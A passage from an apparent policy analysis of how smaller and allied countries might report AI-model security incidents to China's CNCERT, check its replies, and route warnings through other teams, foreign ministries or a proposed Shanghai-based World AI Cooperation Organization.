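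However, such a country has less power to make CNCERT answer and fewer experts to check what it says. If CNCERT replied that the model was safe, the Lao team might have to take its word. The team could protect itself by also writing to the developer and asking another team in the region, perhaps Japan's or Singapore's, to repeat the test. Repeating it would be harder if a copy of the Chinese model ran only on the hospital's computers, but the other team could at least examine the network traffic.

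Japan and South Korea are in between. Their teams have exchanged a good deal of data with CNCERT and would lose something by giving up that relationship. But both countries are American allies and have their own AI companies, and some of what they know about advanced models comes from American partners who would not want it passed to China. They could keep working with CNCERT on malicious servers and faulty Chinese products, and send anything about unreleased models through their foreign ministries, if at all.

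Developing countries may also be able to send warnings through the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has proposed to base in Shanghai and which Xi promoted at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in November 2025. On 28 September 2026, according to Xinhua, the Foreign Ministry repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and offered to keep talking to Washington through the bilateral dialogue. Neither the UN nor the proposed organisation would have CNCERT's contacts among Chinese hosting companies, so a small country that reported an incident through either one would probably still need CNCERT to get the server switched off.
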